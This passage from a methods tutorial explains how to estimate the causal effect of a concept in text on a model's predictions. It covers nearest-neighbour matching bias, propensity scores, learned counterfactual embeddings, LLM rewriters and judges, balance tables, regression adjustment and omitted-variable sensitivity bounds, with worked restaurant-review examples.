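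Sometimes the match is missing because it could hardly exist. Among medical records, a search for a male patient with the same pregnancy will fail however many records there are. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. The usual requirement is that, for some small positive number $\eta$,

$$\eta < P(W=1 \mid Z=z) < 1-\eta$$

where $W$ is 1 if the text has the concept and $Z$ stands for its covariates. In words, texts with any given covariates must have some chance of having the concept and some chance of lacking it. Anyone who only wants the effect for texts that have the concept (the ATT) needs only the second inequality, because nobody has to find matches for the other texts. Adding covariates makes overlap harder to achieve. A review that calls the evening "perfect from start to finish" probably has no counterpart with a rude waiter.

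Researchers also have to decide whether one text can serve as a match more than once. Reusing texts gives closer matches, but one unusual review might then be matched to fifty others. Whatever is unusual about it would affect all fifty comparisons, and a standard error that treated the fifty pairs as independent would be too small.

### Why close matches run out

Let $m(z)$ be the model's average output on texts that have the concept and whose covariates are $z$. If text $i$ lacks the concept and its match $j$ has it, the expected difference between their outputs is

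$$m(z_j) - f(x_i) = \big[m(z_i) - f(x_i)\big] + \big[m(z_j) - m(z_i)\big]$$

If the covariates include all the confounders, the first bracket is the effect we want. The second is the error caused by an inexact match, and it is zero if the matched texts have the same covariates.

Abadie and Imbens (2006), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, worked out how this error changes as the collection grows. With $N$ texts and $k$ continuous covariates, the distance to the nearest match shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$, and the bias shrinks at roughly the same rate. This is because halving the distance between neighbouring points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a square, and $2^k$ times as many in $k$ dimensions.

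The table shows $N^{-1/k}$ for two collection sizes. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the data, so the values aren't actual distances, but they can be compared within each row.

| Continuous covariates | 1,000 texts | 1,000,000 texts | Growth needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 32 times |
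| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1,048,576 times |

With 20 covariates, making the collection a thousand times larger shrinks the gap by less than a third. The random error shrinks much faster, in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, so in large collections the bias exceeds the random error, as it did with the polishing editor.

The rate of $N^{-1/k}$ is somewhat pessimistic, because upward and downward errors from different matches partly cancel. Abadie and Imbens show that, under favourable conditions, the expected bias shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/k}$. Halving the bias with 20 covariates would then take about a thousand times as many texts, rather than a million times as many.

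A large pool of candidates helps if only a few texts need matches. With $k$ covariates, the bias in the ATT becomes negligible if the pool grows faster than $n^{k/2}$, where $n$ is the number of texts to be matched. This condition concerns growth rates and doesn't set a required sample size, but an example gives a sense of scale. For 100 texts, $n^{k/2}$ is 1,000 candidates with three covariates and $10^{20}$ with 20.

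Labels with a few possible values don't slow the rate, because a large enough collection contains exact matches for them. This is one reason Approx works with only a few hundred reviews. Embeddings often consist of hundreds of continuous numbers, but in practice these are strongly related to one another, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller. Still, each property we match on that the model ignores makes the matches worse on the properties it responds to. Matching closely on a few confounders that matter is therefore better than matching loosely on everything we can measure.

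### Subtracting the remaining bias

If we can measure the gap that remains after matching, we can estimate the bias it causes. *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2011) does this with a regression.

Suppose we match reviews that describe a rude waiter with reviews that describe good service, and the average difference in predicted rating is 1.20 stars. The matches average 0.3 points higher than the originals on a 0-to-3 scale of praise for the food. In a regression on the reviews with good service, the predicted rating rises by 0.8 stars for each point of praise. The bias is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 stars, so the corrected effect is 1.20 − 0.24 = 0.96 stars. In practice, the correction applies to each pair separately, so a pair whose reviews praise the food equally keeps its original difference.

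Matching before adjusting with a regression reduces the effect of errors in the regression. Suppose the two groups of reviews differed by 1.5 points of praise before matching and 0.3 points after, and the estimated slope is wrong by 0.2 stars per point. The adjustment would be off by 0.30 stars without matching, but only 0.06 stars with it. A straight line is also more likely to be a good approximation over a short distance than over a long one.

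Abadie and Imbens tested the correction in a small simulation based on data from an American job-training programme. A simple version performed well compared with uncorrected matching and regression, and its confidence intervals also performed well. But the correction works only for measured covariates. If the matches are also longer than the originals and nobody has measured length, the 0.96 still includes the effect of length.

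### The dispute over propensity scores

When texts have too many covariates to match individually, they can be matched on a single number, the propensity score. However, two texts with the same score may be very different. For example, a long review with lukewarm praise and a short, enthusiastic one might both have a 50% chance of describing good service.

In *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, King and Nielsen (2019) argue that this makes the method worse than other matching methods. Matching on the score imitates an experiment in which a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. The two groups are similar on average, but any two individuals may differ. Matching on the covariates themselves imitates an experiment that first pairs similar individuals and then tosses a coin within each pair, which is more precise.

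Researchers often discard the pairs whose scores differ most, to make the groups more alike. King and Nielsen also describe a paradox in which this eventually makes the groups less alike. Once the remaining scores are close, their differences barely reflect differences in the covariates, so further discarding is almost random. It shrinks the sample, which increases chance differences between the groups. Researchers who then try several regressions get more varied answers, and can consciously or unconsciously choose the one they like.

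One reply is that few researchers discard that many pairs. In *Implications of the Propensity Score Matching Paradox in Pharmacoepidemiology*, Ripollone and colleagues (2018) found the paradox in patients' insurance data, but the usual calipers stopped the discarding near the point where the groups were most alike. Another reply is that specifying the analysis in advance removes the temptation to choose among regressions. The criticism also applies only to matching on the propensity score, and King and Nielsen accept other uses of the score, such as weighting.

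These replies are fairly convincing for an average concept effect, but not for the effect on one particular text, because a balanced group doesn't help if that text is poorly matched.

Propensity scores can mislead when the text used to estimate them includes the concept being studied. Gat and colleagues included propensity matching among their baselines, and with one match per review its average error was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for random matching. But they estimated the score with a classifier that read the whole review, including the part about the concept. If a review mentions a rude waiter, its estimated probability of good service is close to zero. Its closest match is therefore a review labelled "good service" whose service hardly sounds good, perhaps because the praise is faint or the label is wrong. Such matches would make the effect look too small. A score based only on the other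 three aspects would avoid this, so the result is not much evidence for King and Nielsen's argument.

### Matching whole documents

Much of the research on matching texts comes from political science, where it had a different purpose. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) studied, among other things, whether scholars cite articles less when they perceive the author to be a woman. Women and men may write about different subjects, so the researchers compared articles with similar content. Their method uses a topic model to estimate the share of each document devoted to each topic. It then matches documents on these shares and on how strongly their words are associated with one group of authors.

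In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2020) tested more than 100 combinations of a way to represent documents and a way to measure the distance between them, and asked people to judge how similar the matched documents were. These judgments are a useful check because two texts can be close by a numerical measure without seeming alike to a reader.

In the citation study, the treatment is who wrote the article, and matching should hold the text fixed, but for a concept effect the treatment is part of the text. A match that resembled the original in every respect would have the same concept value, so the closest text with a different value may be a borderline case. For example, the nearest "good service" review to one about a rude waiter might describe a waiter who was rude at first and later apologised. General similarity measures therefore tend to choose matches in which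 the concept changes as little as possible.

The quality of the matches also depends on what the embedding represents. Gat and colleagues tried an embedding they had trained to predict a review's star rating. Its average error was 0.66, no better than random matching, and it was worse than random matching at getting the direction of effects right. All four aspects affect the star rating, so matching on it can hide their effects, as in the earlier example of the lousy decor. General-purpose embeddings, not trained on ratings, had an error of 0.59.

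### An embedding trained to find counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues trained an embedding to ignore the concept under study and preserve the others. For each review and each intended change, they collected four sets of texts. For the lobster review and a change to good service, the sets might contain these examples:

| Set | Example | Desired similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by ChatGPT | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | Highest |
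| Real reviews with the right labels | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | Second |
| Edits that change a different aspect | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | Third |
| Real reviews with the wrong labels | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | Lowest |

The training process rewards the embedding for ranking the sets in this order. Four sets give six comparisons between a better set and a worse one. For each comparison, the penalty is

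$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\sum_{+} e^{s(x,\,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{+} e^{s(x,\,x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{-} e^{s(x,\,x_-)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the embeddings of two texts, $x_+$ and $x_-$ are texts from the better and the worse set, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the penalty reacts. With one text from each set and $\tau = 0.1$, similarities of 0.9 for the better text and 0.5 for the worse one give a penalty of about 0.02. If the similarities are the other way round, the penalty is about 4.

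ChatGPT is needed only during training. Afterwards, finding a match takes as little as a thousandth of the time it takes to generate a counterfactual. The table shows the average errors with one match per review and with ten, calculated in the same way as for the rewriters.

| Matching method | One match | Average over ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
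| Propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| General-purpose embeddings | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Learned embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The learned embedding is the best of these methods, but even with ten matches its error is higher than the 0.32 for a single ChatGPT rewrite. Both comparisons use human edits of the original as the standard, which favours methods that also edit the original. Toker and colleagues have since compared matching with rewriting on simulated texts, where the correct counterfactual is known.

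The main limitation seems to be the supply of reviews. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the candidates, the learned embedding's error fell to 0.09, so it can find a good counterfactual when one exists. With ordinary candidates, leaving out any of the four sets during training made almost no difference. The sets mattered once the researchers added edits that changed the wrong aspect. The L2 error of the full method then rose from 0.65 to 0.70, while a version not trained to avoid such edits reached 0.83. It is therefore worth checking edited texts before adding them to a pool of candidates.

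The researchers also tested matching on tweets, where the concepts were the writer's age, gender and job. They allowed only matches about a different subject, so a tweet about feminism might be paired with one about climate change. This rule excluded close matches on the same subject, whichever embedding was used. Averaged over one and ten matches, the learned embedding had an error of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for random matching and 0.39 for ChatGPT's rewrites.

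### What averaging several matches can repair

Every method in the table improved with ten matches, even random matching. Averaging reduces the noise from individual matches. If the differences between a match and the ideal counterfactual are random, averaging ten independent matches cuts the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

Averaging over more matches per review doesn't remove systematic differences between the originals and their matches. If the matches are random, the average approaches the model's average output on all reviews that have the new concept value. Averaging the results over all the originals then gives the naive comparison, with all of its confounding. Likewise, if every available good-service review praises the food more warmly than the original, using a hundred of them won't remove that difference.

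Additional matches are also worse, because the closest ones come first. In one experiment by Gat and colleagues, the error of the learned embedding was lowest with about 20 matches and returned to its starting level at about 100. A calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose each match adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the bias of the average over $K$ matches is 0.1 + 0.004 × $K$. The typical total error of the average is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and squared noise.

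| Matches | Bias | Noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

These are errors for a single review. A researcher averaging the effect over 1,000 reviews has less reason to use many matches, because most of the noise already cancels between reviews. With a different match for each review, the noise in the average is only 0.5/√1000 ≈ 0.016, so going from one match to ten would mainly increase the bias. If the 1,000 reviews have to share 100 matches, the noise is at least 0.05, and averaging over several matches per review may still help a little.

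Abadie and Imbens reach a similar conclusion about precision. In large samples with a single continuous covariate, an estimate based on one match has a variance less than 50% above the lowest any method could achieve, and an estimate based on five matches has a variance less than 10% above it.

### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes that the labels are correct, but in a large collection they usually come from a classifier or a language model. Errors in the concept label make the effect look smaller, much as failed edits do. If 10% of the reviews labelled "good service" actually describe bad service, and 10% of those labelled "bad service" describe good service, the estimate is 80% of the true effect, provided the errors are unrelated to everything else.

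Errors in the other labels bring confounding back. Suppose 80% of reviews with good service describe good food, compared with 20% of reviews with bad service. Without matching, the share with good food differs by 60 percentage points. Matching on perfect food labels would reduce this to zero. Now suppose a classifier labels the food correctly 90% of the time:

| Group of reviews | Good food among those labelled "good food" | Good food among those labelled "bad food" |
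|---|---|---|
| Good service | 97% | 31% |
| Bad service | 69% | 3% |

Within each label, the share of reviews that really describe good food still differs by 28 points. Matching on labels that are 90% accurate has removed only about half of the confounding. If good food adds 1.8 stars to the model's predicted rating, the estimated effect of service will be about half a star too high. The matched pairs will look perfectly balanced when checked with the same labels, so balance checks need some other measure of the food.

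Errors that the classifier shares with the explained model are more misleading. Both might take a sarcastic "lovely service, as always" for praise. The review would then count as a good-service match, and the model would rate it as one, so the estimate would not reveal that the model misreads sarcasm.

Gat and colleagues obtained equally good results when ChatGPT, rather than people, labeled the training data for their embedding. They suggest that ChatGPT picked up some opinions that the human labels missed because the annotators disagreed. The result is encouraging, but almost every change to the training made little difference when the candidates stayed the same, so the test was unlikely to reveal a moderate number of wrong labels.

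Keeping only the texts whose labels the classifier is most confident about reduces the errors, but it favours blunt reviews over subtle ones, and the model may respond differently to the two kinds. If the budget is small, it is better spent on having people label a random sample of the matched pairs on every aspect, without seeing the predicted labels. If by their labels the food differs in 28% of the sampled pairs, always in the same direction, the researcher knows the size of the remaining gap and can correct for it as in the regression example.

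## Checking the pairs and allowing for what else changed

People who label a sample of pairs can find other differences besides food quality. The same checks work whether the pairs come from editors, templates, rewriters or matching. The first check is whether the concept itself changed, because adjusting an estimate for length is pointless if a fifth of the edits failed to make the waiter polite.

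### Whether the concept changed

The most reliable check is to have people rate the texts. Raters should see one text at a time, in random order, without knowing which texts are edits. They should rate the strength of the concept as well as its value, because some edits exaggerate the concept.

Several people should rate each text, because they won't always agree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), language models rewrote academic claims, and annotators judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. The annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. One annotator's labels may therefore give a fair idea of the failure rate but be a poor basis for deciding which pairs to discard.

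For thousands of pairs, researchers usually use a classifier or a language model as the judge, which must not be the model under test. *Truth or Twist?* compared 15 judges with 90 human participants. The judges that best matched the participants tended to come from a different model family than the rewriter and not to have been trained on the dataset. Judges with both traits were the best match about twice as often as they were the worst. Judges trained on the dataset were the worst match more often than the best, although they were generally the most accurate at labelling ordinary texts.

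Even the best judge differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average, and judges could be too lenient or too strict. In one experiment, people found that 62% of a model's rewritten film-review sentences had the new sentiment, while the figure was 84% to 88% for seven judges. When the same model rewrote inference examples, people accepted every rewrite, but the judges accepted only 56% to 72%. (The paper describes its differences as judge minus people, but some rates would then exceed 100%, so the figures here assume people minus judge.) People saw only 45 rewrites per dataset, so their percentages are rough. The gaps are still too large to trust a judge without first comparing it with people on the same kind of text.

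### A rewriter that marks its own work

Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, used one language model for both jobs. In an earnings call, executives present their company's results to financial analysts. Matera trained a model to predict the analysts' forecasts from company data and the text of the call. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, then rewrote the executives' remarks in one of six ways, such as making them sound more optimistic or more cautious. Matera interprets the resulting change in the prediction as the effect of language with the information held fixed.

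A separate instance of Llama 3 70B was prompted to judge whether each rewrite kept "the same numbers and structure" while clearly changing the tone. Matera argues that using the same model for both tasks makes the comparisons more reliable, because both instances represent language in the same way. But this similarity is also a danger, because if Llama treats "surpassing expectations" as a matter of tone when it writes, it will probably do so again when it judges.

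The rewrites in the paper's own examples change the news as well as the tone. Performance that was "in line with our expectations" becomes "excellent, surpassing expectations", and "steady demand" becomes "accelerating demand" with revenue growth next quarter. Neither rewrite alters a number, so both could pass, but an analyst who raised a forecast after hearing them would be reacting to news. Matera had also masked every numeral in the transcripts before training the predictive model, so the changes the judge was looking for could hardly affect the result, while nobody checked the facts expressed in words. Matera estimates that optimistic language raises forecast earnings by about 0.35% of the share price, but some unknown part of that is the effect of better news.

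No person checked the rewrites, and the paper doesn't report how many the judge rejected. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether uncertain cases were kept. A better check would use a judge from another model family and ask separately about numbers, factual claims and each of the other five tones. It would also have people label a few hundred of the same pairs.

### A balance table for five pairs

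A balance table shows which other properties moved. For each property, it compares the average in the versions with the concept, $\bar{z}_1$, and in those without it, $\bar{z}_0$. The standardised mean difference puts all the properties on one scale:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{z}_1 - \bar{z}_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations in the two groups.

Suppose an editor changes the service from bad to good in five reviews. They had 40, 60, 80, 110 and 160 words, and now have 48, 70, 92, 118 and 172. The average rises from 90 to 100, and the standard deviations are 46.9 and 47.9, so the SMD for length is 10 / 47.4 = 0.21. The other rows come from similar invented data:

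| Property | Bad service | Good service | SMD | Pairs where it rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 90 | 100 | 0.21 | 5 / 0 |
| Readability (words per sentence) | 16 | 16 | 0.00 | 3 / 2 |
| Sentiment outside the remarks on service (−2 to 2) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 3 / 0 |
| Typos | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.35 | 0 / 4 |
| Praise for the food (0 to 3) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 2 / 0 |

This editor corrects typos and makes the rest of the review more cheerful. The sentiment row leaves out the remarks on service because even a perfect edit would change them. A real table needs far more than five pairs. Additions and removals should have separate tables, since opposite changes would cancel in a joint one.

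Medical researchers often take an SMD above 0.1 as a warning, but that rule doesn't suit pairs very well. The denominator reflects how much reviews vary, and they vary enormously in length. A change that affects every pair can therefore have a small SMD, which is why the last column is useful. Sentence length has an SMD of zero even though it changed in all five pairs. Such changes are harmless in a signed average but can inflate a flip rate.

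How much an imbalance matters also depends on the model. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise the bias from an omitted property as its "impact times its imbalance", the same product as in the bias formula for the polishing editor. For example, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, used GPT-4-Turbo to make polite prompts impolite and impolite ones polite, then compared the lengths of its answers. The polite prompts averaged 33.5 tokens and the impolite ones 31.5, an SMD of only 0.08. But in their regression, each extra token in the prompt went with 1.02 extra tokens in the answer, so the imbalance corresponds to about 2 tokens of answer length. That is not negligible, since politeness shortened the answers by only 12.4 tokens.

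A table can't include properties nobody thought to measure. Comparing originals with texts rewritten twice, or reading 50 pairs closely, may suggest rows to add.

### What edit distance and similarity miss

Many researchers replace the table with a single number, such as the edit distance, which counts the changed words or characters. But as Yang and colleagues point out, the changed words don't determine the change in meaning. In "The waiter was rude, but the lobster was excellent," replacing "rude" with "friendly" changes one word and makes the intended change to the concept, but it leaves a "but" that no longer makes sense. "We waited forty minutes for a table" and "It took them two thirds of an hour to seat us" share hardly any words but mean the same thing.

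Embedding similarity handles the second case better than the first. It also penalizes the intended change, so an edit that fails to change the concept can get a nearly perfect score. Alavi and colleagues report a similarity of 0.932 between original and rewritten prompts and conclude that the rewrites largely preserve the prompts' characteristics. That figure is hard to interpret without the scores for a known good edit and a known bad one. One of their rewrites also adds a question mark, which would barely affect the similarity, just as correcting a typo would.

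Limits on overlap and length can catch gross failures. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models as judges, sensibly adjusts such limits to the type of change and the length of the text, since a rewrite meant to be concise has to lose words. But a rewrite that drops only the word "not" would pass almost any overlap limit, even though the change can reverse the meaning.

### What discarding bad pairs does to the average

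Discarding bad pairs limits the estimate to the texts whose pairs pass the check, much as a caliper does in matching, and these are mostly the texts that were easy to edit. Suppose 600 of 1,000 reviews mention the service in a single sentence, and its effect on the score is 0.3. The other 400 discuss the service throughout, and the effect is 0.8. The average effect across all 1,000 reviews is 0.50. If 95% of the simple edits pass the check but only 40% of the difficult ones do, 570 and 160 pairs remain, and their average effect is 0.41.

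Repairing failed edits by hand avoids this. If that isn't practical, the researcher can weight the pairs that pass the check. Here, weights of 600/570 and 400/160 restore the average of 0.50. Weighting works only if every type of review has some pairs that pass and, within each type, passing is unrelated to the size of the effect.

Alavi and colleagues kept only pairs in which the two prompts differed in length by at most five tokens, which left 15,961 of 20,000 pairs. They read 100 of the excluded pairs and found that most differed more in length because GPT-4-Turbo had also corrected the grammar. The remaining prompts are therefore probably better written than the full sample. The limit also excludes elaborate politeness, such as "I'd be very grateful if you could". They got consistent results when they repeated the analysis on all the pairs, which suggests that the length limit did not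 drive the findings.

They also state that the remaining pairs differ only in politeness, but a length limit can't guarantee this, because correcting a misspelt word may change the length by one token or not at all. Only 20.8% of the original prompts were polite, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the polite versions, and the effect of any tidying that the limit missed would look like an effect of politeness. Separate estimates for each direction of rewriting would help show whether this happened.

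### Regressing out the measured changes

Instead of discarding pairs with off-target changes, researchers can estimate what those changes contribute. For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the output for the version with the concept minus the output for the version without it, and let $d_{1i}, d_{2i}, \ldots$ be the differences in length, typos and so on, taken in the same direction. The regression is

$$\Delta_i = \tau + \beta_1 d_{1i} + \beta_2 d_{2i} + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

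The intercept $\tau$ is the predicted difference for a pair in which none of the measured properties changed, so it is the adjusted effect. Bias-corrected matching makes a similar adjustment to each match.

Suppose the average difference in score is 0.30 in pairs where the editor corrected no typos, 0.42 with one correction, 0.49 with two and 0.59 with three, with equally many pairs in each group. The raw average is 0.45. The fitted line rises by 0.09 for each corrected typo and has an intercept of 0.31. Centring the $d$ variables first, as some programs do by default, would undo the adjustment because the intercept would again be the raw 0.45.

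Regression recovers the true effect for the polishing editor from earlier, who raises the polish of every edited text by 0.5. Additions have a polish difference of +0.5 and a score difference of 0.9, while removals have a polish difference of −0.5 and a score difference of 0.1. The line through these two points has an intercept of 0.5, which is the true effect, even if 80% of the pairs are additions. But if the editor instead raises polish by 0.5 when adding the concept and lowers it by 0.5 when removing it, every pair has a polish difference of +0.5 and a score difference of 0.9. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so regression can't separate the effect of polish from the effect of the concept.

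Real cases usually fall in between. If the polish difference averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the intercept, where the difference is zero, is three standard deviations from the mean. Its standard error is then about three times that of the raw average, so the same precision requires about ten times as many pairs. The estimate also depends on the relationship staying linear over a range with almost no observations. Adding pairs that deliberately hold the property fixed would help far more than adding ordinary ones.

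Measurement error also limits the adjustment. If half of the variation in the measured polish differences is noise, the estimated slope is half as steep as it should be, and the adjustment removes only half of the bias. Automatic readability scores are crude enough for this to be a serious concern.

Adjustment can also remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. In the hiring example, including education in the regression would move the estimate from the total effect of 0.30 to something close to the direct effect of 0.05. Alavi and colleagues adjusted for the length of the prompt, which changed the estimated effect of politeness from −12.4 to −14.4 tokens. But being polite takes extra words, so a company that wants to know how politeness from its staff would affect the length of the answers needs the unadjusted estimate of −12.4.

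The direct effect may not be −14.4 either. The regression pooled all the prompts instead of using differences within pairs, so its slope of 1.02 mostly reflects long prompts' tendency to ask for more. Adding "could you please" makes a prompt longer without enlarging the task. A regression on within-pair differences would use only the changes in length that the rewriting caused.

### Adjusting for the rest of the text

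A list of measured properties will always be incomplete, but adjusting for the whole text by putting its embedding into the regression does not work, because the embedding contains the concept. In every pair, some combination of the embedding's numbers changes with the concept, as polish did when it reversed with the concept, so the intercept loses its meaning.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, studied this problem in collections without pairs. To learn whether polite emails get faster replies, a researcher has to compare polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike. But a full description of an email determines whether it is polite, so no polite email has a rude counterpart with the same description, which is known in matching as a lack of overlap.

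Gui and Veitch solve this by discarding information. They train a language model to predict each text's outcome twice, once as if the text had the attribute and once as if it lacked it, and keep only these two predictions. They then estimate how likely a text with those predictions is to have the attribute, and combine this probability with the predictions in an estimator that tolerates moderate errors in the predictions. This removes whatever reveals the attribute but has no bearing on the outcome, so texts with and without the attribute can become comparable again.

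The method was tested on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated sales, so that the true effect was known. In one setting with strong confounding and a true effect of 1, the average error was 0.059, compared with 0.376 for using the language model's predictions alone. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 57% to 87% of simulations, depending on the setting, but the simpler method's intervals almost never contained it.

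On real complaints to an American consumer agency, the adjustment reversed the sign of politeness's estimated effect. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. The adjusted estimate was that politeness raised the probability by 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. The new sign is plausible, but judging by the simulations, the interval is probably too narrow.

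Lin and colleagues distinguish two effects that such a study might estimate. The natural effect of humour in film scripts includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, such as optimism. The isolated effect compares humorous and humourless scripts after giving the rest of the text the same distribution in both groups. A perfect set of pairs measures an isolated effect, but if the editor lets in some optimism along with the jokes, the pairs measure something between the two.

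To estimate an isolated effect without pairs, researchers have to summarise the rest of the text, and Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off in how detailed that summary should be. A more detailed summary predicts readers' responses better but tends to reveal whether the text has the attribute, which reduces overlap. In Amazon reviews with simulated votes for helpfulness, summaries with more word categories brought the estimates closer to the truth, although overlap got worse. In the study of weight-loss drugs, less detail sometimes helped. Compressing two large embeddings to 200 numbers moved both estimates from outside a clinical trial's confidence interval to inside it.

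When a second model predicts how people would react to rewritten texts, as in the study of earnings calls, the rewrites have their own overlap requirement. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, point out that the rewrites must resemble texts the second model could learn from. If Llama's rewrites don't sound like anything an executive would say, the predicted reactions are unreliable. Guo and colleagues inspected their rewrites by hand and found no significant bias, but they advise others to validate each new kind of rewrite.

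### Bounds for what nobody measured

Some off-target changes will escape every table. Cinelli and Hazlett show how large the resulting bias in a regression could be:

$$|\text{bias}| = \text{se} \times \sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\, R_D^2}{1 - R_D^2} \times \text{df}}$$

Here se is the standard error of the estimate and df is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. $R_D^2$ is the share of the variation in the treatment that the omitted property explains after accounting for the measured ones. $R_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains.

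In an example about survivors of attacks on villages in Darfur, those who had been injured scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, with a standard error of 0.023 and 783 degrees of freedom. Gender was one of the strongest known influences. For an omitted property as strong as gender, $R_Y^2$ is at most 12.5% and $R_D^2$ is 0.9%. The formula gives a bias of 0.022, which would leave an effect of 0.075.

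They also propose a robustness value, the strength that an omitted property would need in both respects to reduce the estimate to zero. With $t$ as the estimate divided by its standard error,

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{g^4 + 4g^2} - g^2\right), \qquad g = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{df}}}$$

For the Darfur study this is 13.9%. Collecting more data doesn't raise it systematically, because $t$ and $\sqrt{\text{df}}$ grow together.

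Pairs fit into this framework if we treat each text as an observation and give each pair its own baseline. Without other covariates, the formula then becomes approximately

$$|\text{bias}| \approx s_\Delta \times |r| \times \frac{|\bar{d}|}{s_d}$$

where $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the score differences, $\bar{d}$ and $s_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences in the omitted property, and $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of differences. Suppose 400 pairs give an effect of 0.30 with $s_\Delta = 1$, and the omitted property explains 5% of the variation in the score differences, so $r$ is about 0.22.

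| Average off-target change, in standard deviations | $R_D^2$ | Possible bias | Effect that might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.67 | −0.37 |

The robustness value in this example is 26%, which would look reassuring in a study of people. It is much less reassuring for pairs, because an editor or rewriter with a consistent habit can easily produce an $R_D^2$ of 90%. An unmeasured change that consistent would need to explain only 1% of the variation in the score differences to account for the whole effect. Researchers who report a robustness value for pairs should therefore also say how consistent the unmeasured changes could plausibly be.

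Researchers can use measured properties to judge how much an omitted one might bias an estimate. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations, find that even an omitted property three times as strong as gender would leave an effect of 0.030 in Darfur. They warn that using a measured property's own $R^2$ values directly can seriously understate the bias, and they give formulas that correct for this. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can mislead when the measured properties are correlated with the omitted ones. In texts they nearly always are, since an editor who corrects spelling probably improves punctuation too.

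The formula above assumes a linear regression. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems, describes how later work extended it to models of any shape, and *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound of the same product form for correlations, without assuming a linear model. Lin and colleagues adapted the extended version to text. Their bound is

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

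where $\sigma$ and $\nu$ are the two quantities in their robustness value, and the researcher chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to represent how much the omitted parts of the text could add to predictions of the outcome and to the weights that balance the two groups.

The study of weight-loss drugs found realistic values for $C_Y$ and $C_D$ by removing known categories of words from the summary, such as exercise and healing, and measuring how much explanatory power was lost. None of these losses was large enough to change the sign of the estimate. A researcher with pairs can similarly leave length or typos out of the regression and see how far the intercept moves. If dropping typos moves it from 0.31 to 0.45, an unmeasured habit of the same editor could plausibly move it by a similar amount.

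## Comparing the effect with that of harmless rewording

Balance tables, regressions and bounds all require some idea of what else changed in the pairs. Yang and colleagues propose a check that doesn't. They also reword each text, keeping both the concept and the meaning, and compare how much the rewording and the counterfactual edit each change the model's output.

For example, in the medical exam questions discussed earlier, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the smaller model's answers, but having GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence in each question changed 14.1% (p = 0.27 for the difference). Only the larger model showed some evidence of responding to gender more than to rewording (p = 0.04).

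The paraphrase baseline is how much a model's output changes when the input is harmlessly reworded. It measures how sensitive the model is to wording in general. An edit that targets a concept has to change the output by more than this baseline before we attribute the change to that concept.

### Matching the size of the edit

Paraphrases that alter more of a text also change more answers, as the earlier figures for Llama 3.1 8B showed. Comparing a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 20% could therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a heavy rewrite with a light paraphrase could make an effect appear where there is none.

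Yang and colleagues count the tokens that the targeted edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the length of the original. They then ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same percentage of tokens, giving it up to 50 attempts and telling it how far off it was. In one 58-token patient message, the gender swap changed one token, and the matching paraphrase turned "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache".

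For edits to gender, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target amount of change. Matching was harder when the edit rewrote much of the text. Of 196 targets above 20%, GPT-5.2 fell short on 153, by 27 percentage points on average. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the baseline too low, which biases the comparison towards finding an effect.

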